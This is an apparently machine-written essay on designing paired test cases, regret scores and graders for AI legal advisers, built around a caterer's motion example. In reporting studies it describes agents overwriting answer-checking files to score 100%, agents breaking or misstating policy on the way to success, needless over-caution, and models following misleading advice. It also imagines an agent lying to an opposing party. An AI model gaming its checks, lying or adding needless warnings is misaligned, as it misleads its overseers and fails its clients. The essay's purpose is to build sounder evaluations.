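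In version A, the motion has a 10% chance of success, so filing is worth $41,000 and not filing is worth $50,000. In version B, the judge favours the caterer's side of the legal point, which raises the chance to 0.4. Her prospects with a jury stay the same, at 50% now and 40% if the motion fails and the hotel has read her partner's email. Filing is then worth:

0.4 × $100,000 + 0.6 × $40,000 − $5,000 = $59,000

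The wrong choice costs $9,000 in either version, because 10% and 40% are equally far from the break-even chance of 25%. A designer can find that point for other cases too. Let D be the damages, F the cost of the motion, p the chance of winning at trial now, and r the chance after a failed motion. If the two sides split the savings from settling evenly, filing breaks even when its chance of success is:

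q* = [(p − r)D + F] / [(1 − r)D]

Suppose a plaintiff has a $200,000 claim and a 60% chance of winning it without filing a motion (p). The motion costs $8,000. It wins the whole claim if granted, but lowers the chance of winning to 45% if denied (r). Filing breaks even when the motion has about a 34.5% chance of being granted (q*). A new pair of test cases could set that chance at 15% in one and 54% in the other. Filing in the first case or not filing in the second would each lose the plaintiff about $21,500 on average.

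The designer also has to rule out unintended steps that would work better. If the caterer could prove the signing date without the emails, filing in version B would be worth $65,000. If she could wait for a deposition, waiting might beat both choices. She might also do better by threatening to file. A hotel that knows about the favourable judge expects to pay $64,000 after a ruling, plus legal fees, so it should prefer to settle for a little over $59,000 today. The designer should therefore state in the case file that the whole email chain is the caterer's only proof, that today is the last day to file, and that the hotel's $50,000 offer is final until the judge rules.

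The test also has to specify how the hotel bargains. If the caterer always got the hotel's maximum, filing in version B would be worth only $1,000 more than not filing.

The best example to follow when writing the pairs comes from coding. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of programming tasks to test whether agents take precautions they don't need. One version of a task might mention that another system already runs all the tests, which makes it unnecessary for the agent to repeat them. The fact that determines whether a precaution is needed always describes the situation and never tells the agent what to do. Two experts checked every pair. A legal file should likewise give the date of Maria's last payment without adding that the debt is too old.

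Legal pairs exist too, though not for procedural strategy. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) altered Chinese criminal cases in ways that should change the answer, such as making an intentional act negligent, and in ways that shouldn't, such as changing the defendant's gender. The legal AI models they tested often reacted to the irrelevant changes. The caterer's pair should therefore have a third version with the same judge as version A but different names and reworded emails. *LexFlip* (2026), which tests one-word changes such as "must" to "may", lists the lack of such a reworded control as a limitation.

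### 3. Give the client a request and aims to discover

The simulated caterer starts by asking for a motion for summary judgment. As in DLawBench, she reveals other facts only when the adviser asks about them. She wants money more than a public ruling, she can afford to take a fair gamble, and she has never read to the bottom of the email chain.

The designer should write these aims down before any model takes the test, since they determine the right answer. The aims can also be the one fact that differs between versions. Suppose a second caterer, facing the judge in version A, values a public ruling at $60,000. A trial is worth $60,000 to her, $30,000 in money plus half the value of the ruling, so she should turn down the $50,000. An adviser that never asks what its clients want will give one of the two caterers the wrong advice.

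A client's request can mislead the adviser just as bad advice can, and models are poor at resisting bad advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among infected websites, choosing the best online deal among scams, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. A second AI model offered suggestions at each step. The six models' success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points when the second model was trying to mislead them, and rose by 19.9 points when it was trying to help.

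The models could often tell that the bad advice was bad. When asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave misleading suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. But while doing the task, they either didn't make this assessment or didn't act on it. The experiment had only 24 tasks, and Maria isn't trying to trick anyone, so the size of the effect may differ in legal advice.

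A legal test can use the same rating. After the adviser drafts the caterer's motion, the evaluator describes the case to the same model in a new conversation and asks how much filing the motion would be worth, without mentioning that the caterer wants to file. If the answer is that filing would lose money, the model probably drafted the motion because she wanted it.

Robinson and colleagues also built a program that made the models judge each suggestion separately before acting. It recovered 36.4 points of the performance lost to bad advice, but lowered performance by 17.2 points when the advice was good. This is another reason to include Version B, in which the caterer asks for the same motion and is right.

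### 4. Leave every exit open

The test must always let the adviser recommend doing nothing, settling or seeing a lawyer. If it accepts only a finished motion, as a LAB-style task might, it can't reward good advice in version A.

These exits create shortcuts, as an older test shows. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues had agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A program compared the company's database with the correct final version. Some requests were impossible, such as changing a ticket that didn't allow changes, so the correct result was an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Paired scenarios remove most of this advantage, because an adviser that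 always says "do nothing" is wrong in half of them.

Referring a client to a lawyer should carry some regret, or an adviser could get a perfect score by referring everyone. Suppose a consultation costs the caterer $1,000 and the lawyer always gives the right answer. Referring her then has a regret of $1,000 in both versions. That seems about right, since a referral is much better than guessing but worse than knowing the right answer. Clients who depend on free legal aid risk being turned away. If half of them are turned away and then guess, with an average regret of $4,500, the referral has an average regret of $2,250.

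### 5. Let the opponent reply, and replay the decision

The simulated hotel has to respond to what the adviser does. Taking its replies from the record of a real case would be easier, but they stop making sense once the adviser departs from that record. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured this by switching agents to a different model partway through their work. After an early switch, a grader relying on the original record would have judged 92% to 97% of the later decisions against a situation that never arose in the new run.

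The evaluator can then replay the caterer's decision with and without the motion. This method, called *branching continuations*, already exists for games. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) restores the same position for every possible move, has one fixed player continue for up to a set number of moves, and averages the change in score. In a legal test, a player that bargains badly after a failed motion will make filing look worse than it is, so the evaluator should use the strongest player available and repeat the test with a different one.

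Playing out every decision would take a lot of compute. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) branches from at most four decisions in each run of a coding agent, favouring those where the agent was uncertain and its action would change something. In a legal test, the equivalent decisions involve payments, disclosures, filings, signatures and deadlines that are about to pass. But an adviser can be fully confident when it falls into a trap, so the evaluator should always branch from the planned trap.

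The judge's random rulings make the estimates noisy, so reliably detecting the $9,000 advantage of filing in version B would take about 84 continuations. The designer can use fewer continuations because she chose the judge's probabilities. She can run the case separately after a granted motion and after a denied one, then weight the results by 0.4 and 0.6, so that only the bargaining varies. If settlements have a standard deviation of $5,000, ten continuations each for a granted motion, a denied motion and no motion are enough to estimate the difference between filing and not filing with a standard error of about $2,000.

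Noise also exaggerates regret. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured regret by branching in simulated household and science tasks, where the options included quitting. They point out that comparing a choice with whichever branch happened to turn out best overstates regret. Suppose filing and settling are worth the same, and the evaluator estimates each with a standard error of $4,500. One will look better by chance, so an adviser will appear to have an average regret of about $2,500 whichever it recommends. The evaluator can avoid this by using half the continuations to identify the best option and the other half to measure how much better it is than the recommended one.

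### 6. Keep three scores apart

The three scores measure step validity, regret, and warnings about irreversible steps. Validity is the easiest to score, and a step checker gives the caterer's motion full marks in both versions.

Regret separates advisers that the checker can't tell apart.

| Adviser's habit | Regret in version A | Regret in version B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always file | $9,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
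| Never file | $0 | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| Always pay $1,000 to see a lawyer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| File only before the favourable judge | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A coin flip also averages $4,500. Only an adviser that tells the two cases apart scores zero.

An average can hide a rare but very large loss. An adviser that is right for 99 clients and costs the hundredth $450,000 has an average regret of $4,500. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps harmful violations out of its overall reliability score for this reason and reports their severity separately. A test of legal advice should list the largest regrets next to the average.

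The third score measures whether the adviser warned the client before she took a step she couldn't reverse. Filing is the right choice in version B, but the hotel will still read the partner's email, and the caterer should know that before she agrees. To get credit, the adviser has to name the danger before the filing, and a general reminder that litigation is risky doesn't count.

An adviser could get a perfect score on this test by warning about everything, so the test also needs pairs of cases that differ in whether a warning is useful. In one version the hotel has never seen the emails, and in the other it already has them, so the warning is pointless. Luo and colleagues measured over-caution this way. Across eight models, coding agents took a given precaution in 48.4% of runs when nothing ruled it out, and in 24.2% when the file showed it was unnecessary.

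Both rates matter because a model can have a low rate of unnecessary precautions by seldom taking any. This is the main reason Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 11.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded most to the evidence, and its rate of precautions fell from 51.3% to 17.7% when they were unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 took precautions much more often, with corresponding rates of 78.7% and 58.7%.

Ordinary tests would miss most unnecessary precautions, because 92.7% of the runs with them still completed the task. But developers would have accepted the work as it was in only 38% of those runs, compared with 78% of the runs without them. Litigants may be less able than developers to spot needless warnings, but a litigant who gets a warning with every step will probably stop reading them.

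### Judging the route as well as the result

Regret depends on the recommended step, but some failures show up only in the full trajectory. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how three models had reached the correct result in τ-bench runs. In 27% to 78% of the recorded successes, depending on the model and the type of task, the agent had done something wrong on the way, such as breaking a company policy or misstating it to the customer. Disqualifying these runs lowered the share of tasks that a model completed on all four attempts from between 18% and 58% to between 2% and 24%. GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the three models, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

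A legal agent could similarly get the caterer a good settlement by lying to the hotel, so the evaluator has to check the agent's trajectory to enforce the hard limits on dishonesty and disobedience.

She should be more careful about marking down an unusual approach. *AgentLens* (2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful coding runs as "Lucky Passes", in which a weak process happened to produce a working program. It separated these from runs that took an unusual but sensible route. In the caterer's case, an adviser that recommends filing in version B without looking at the judge's record is just lucky, and version A will show that.

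Good questions don't guarantee good advice either. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took simulated medical consultations and had each model regenerate its final diagnosis ten times from the same conversation. The diagnosis usually stayed the same, but for weaker models it was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of cases. An evaluator can likewise regenerate the last message of a legal interview. If the adviser has found the email and the judge's record but recommends filing in only half of the repeats, asking better questions won't fix its advice.

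### Repeated runs and sample size

The caterer gets one chance to decide, so an adviser that is usually right may still be too unreliable for her. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of m runs, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. An adviser that is right in eight of ten runs on a task has a pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%. The evaluator averages this score over all tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored below 25% on τ-bench's shop tasks with k = 8.

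For paired scenarios, a run should count as a success only if the adviser gets both versions right. If it gets each version right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get both right 64% of the time.

Newer models are more accurate, but they haven't become much more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task, and found that many still failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one pass through the test to another. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.5% all five times, so it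 solved some tasks reliably and consistently failed others. A legal test should report these three rates for each trap.

A test needs enough different cases, and repeating runs doesn't make up for having too few. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that build video games, can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points between two typical models with its 84 tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 288 paired situations and three runs of each, which should detect differences of 8 to 10 points.

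If two advisers get different results on 30% of the pairs in a legal test, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between them would take about 230 pairs, and a 5-point difference about 930. The test would need more if many pairs cover the same rule, because an adviser that doesn't know the rule will fail them all. With ten pairs for each rule and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, detecting the 10-point difference would take about 640 pairs. Adding new traps therefore helps more than adding new versions of Maria.

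### Leaked answers and faulty grading

Zhu and colleagues turned common mistakes in agent tests into a three-part checklist. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the skill in question, a passing grade should mean that the agent solved the task, and the published report should describe the test's weaknesses. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, problems with the grading in seven, and gaps in the reporting in all ten.

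In SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming work, the agent could overwrite the files that checked its answers and score 100% without doing any work. A legal agent's case folder must not contain the answer key, the other version of the case or the hotel's private instructions. Agents may also study how a test is scored and aim for the score instead of helping the client, so the evaluator should hide the scoring rules and read a sample of trajectories.

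Famous cases can also give away the answer, because a model may have read the judgment in training. Invented cases avoid this until someone publishes them. After that, the break-even formula can supply new figures. The pairing also gives some protection, because remembering the caterer's story doesn't reveal which judge she has drawn.

The answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Researchers have since corrected the airline and shop tasks, according to *SEATauBench* (2026). For a legal test, two lawyers who haven't seen the key should work through each pair and look for any better step the designer missed.

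AI graders should do as little as possible. *GroundEval* (2026) replaces them with fixed rules wherever the designer can specify the correct situation in advance, and a program can likewise check for deadlines and missing defences. The simulated client can end by asking the adviser to name one step, which the program then carries out, so that no grader has to interpret vague advice. An AI grader is still useful for judging whether a warning was specific enough. Luo and colleagues' grader matched human labels on 96.5% of 200 held-out runs. A legal grader would need to be tested separately against lawyers' judgments, and it shouldn't be told which version of a case it is reading.

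### Checking the test against lawyers and real cases

Experienced litigators should take the test under the same conditions as the models. Without their scores, nobody can tell whether an average regret of $2,000 is good or bad. Evaluations often lack human scores. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through the checklist point by point and names the lack of a human baseline as its main weakness.

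If most of the lawyers miss a trap, the designer should find out why. They may be overconfident, as lawyers often are about their own cases, or the file may be misleading. If they agree with the answer key on the rule-based traps but not on the caterer's motion, the designer should ask each of them how likely the motion is to succeed. A lawyer who thinks it has a 30% chance in version A is right to file it on that estimate, and the file probably doesn't make the judge's record clear.

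It is harder to tell whether a good score predicts good advice outside the test. To find out, Pan and colleagues trained a model to make better choices at their decision points, and it then completed more software tasks that it had never seen. This suggests that their test measures something useful, despite its reliance on hindsight.

Nobody can safely repeat that experiment on real litigants, but researchers could test AI advisers on closed cases in which a party refused a settlement offer, using the same cases for lawyers and forecasting programs. The comparison would be incomplete, because a case might have gone differently with another adviser. But if the advisers with the lowest regret on the paired scenarios do no better than the others on the real cases, the designer should suspect that her test mostly measures skill at handling invented cases.
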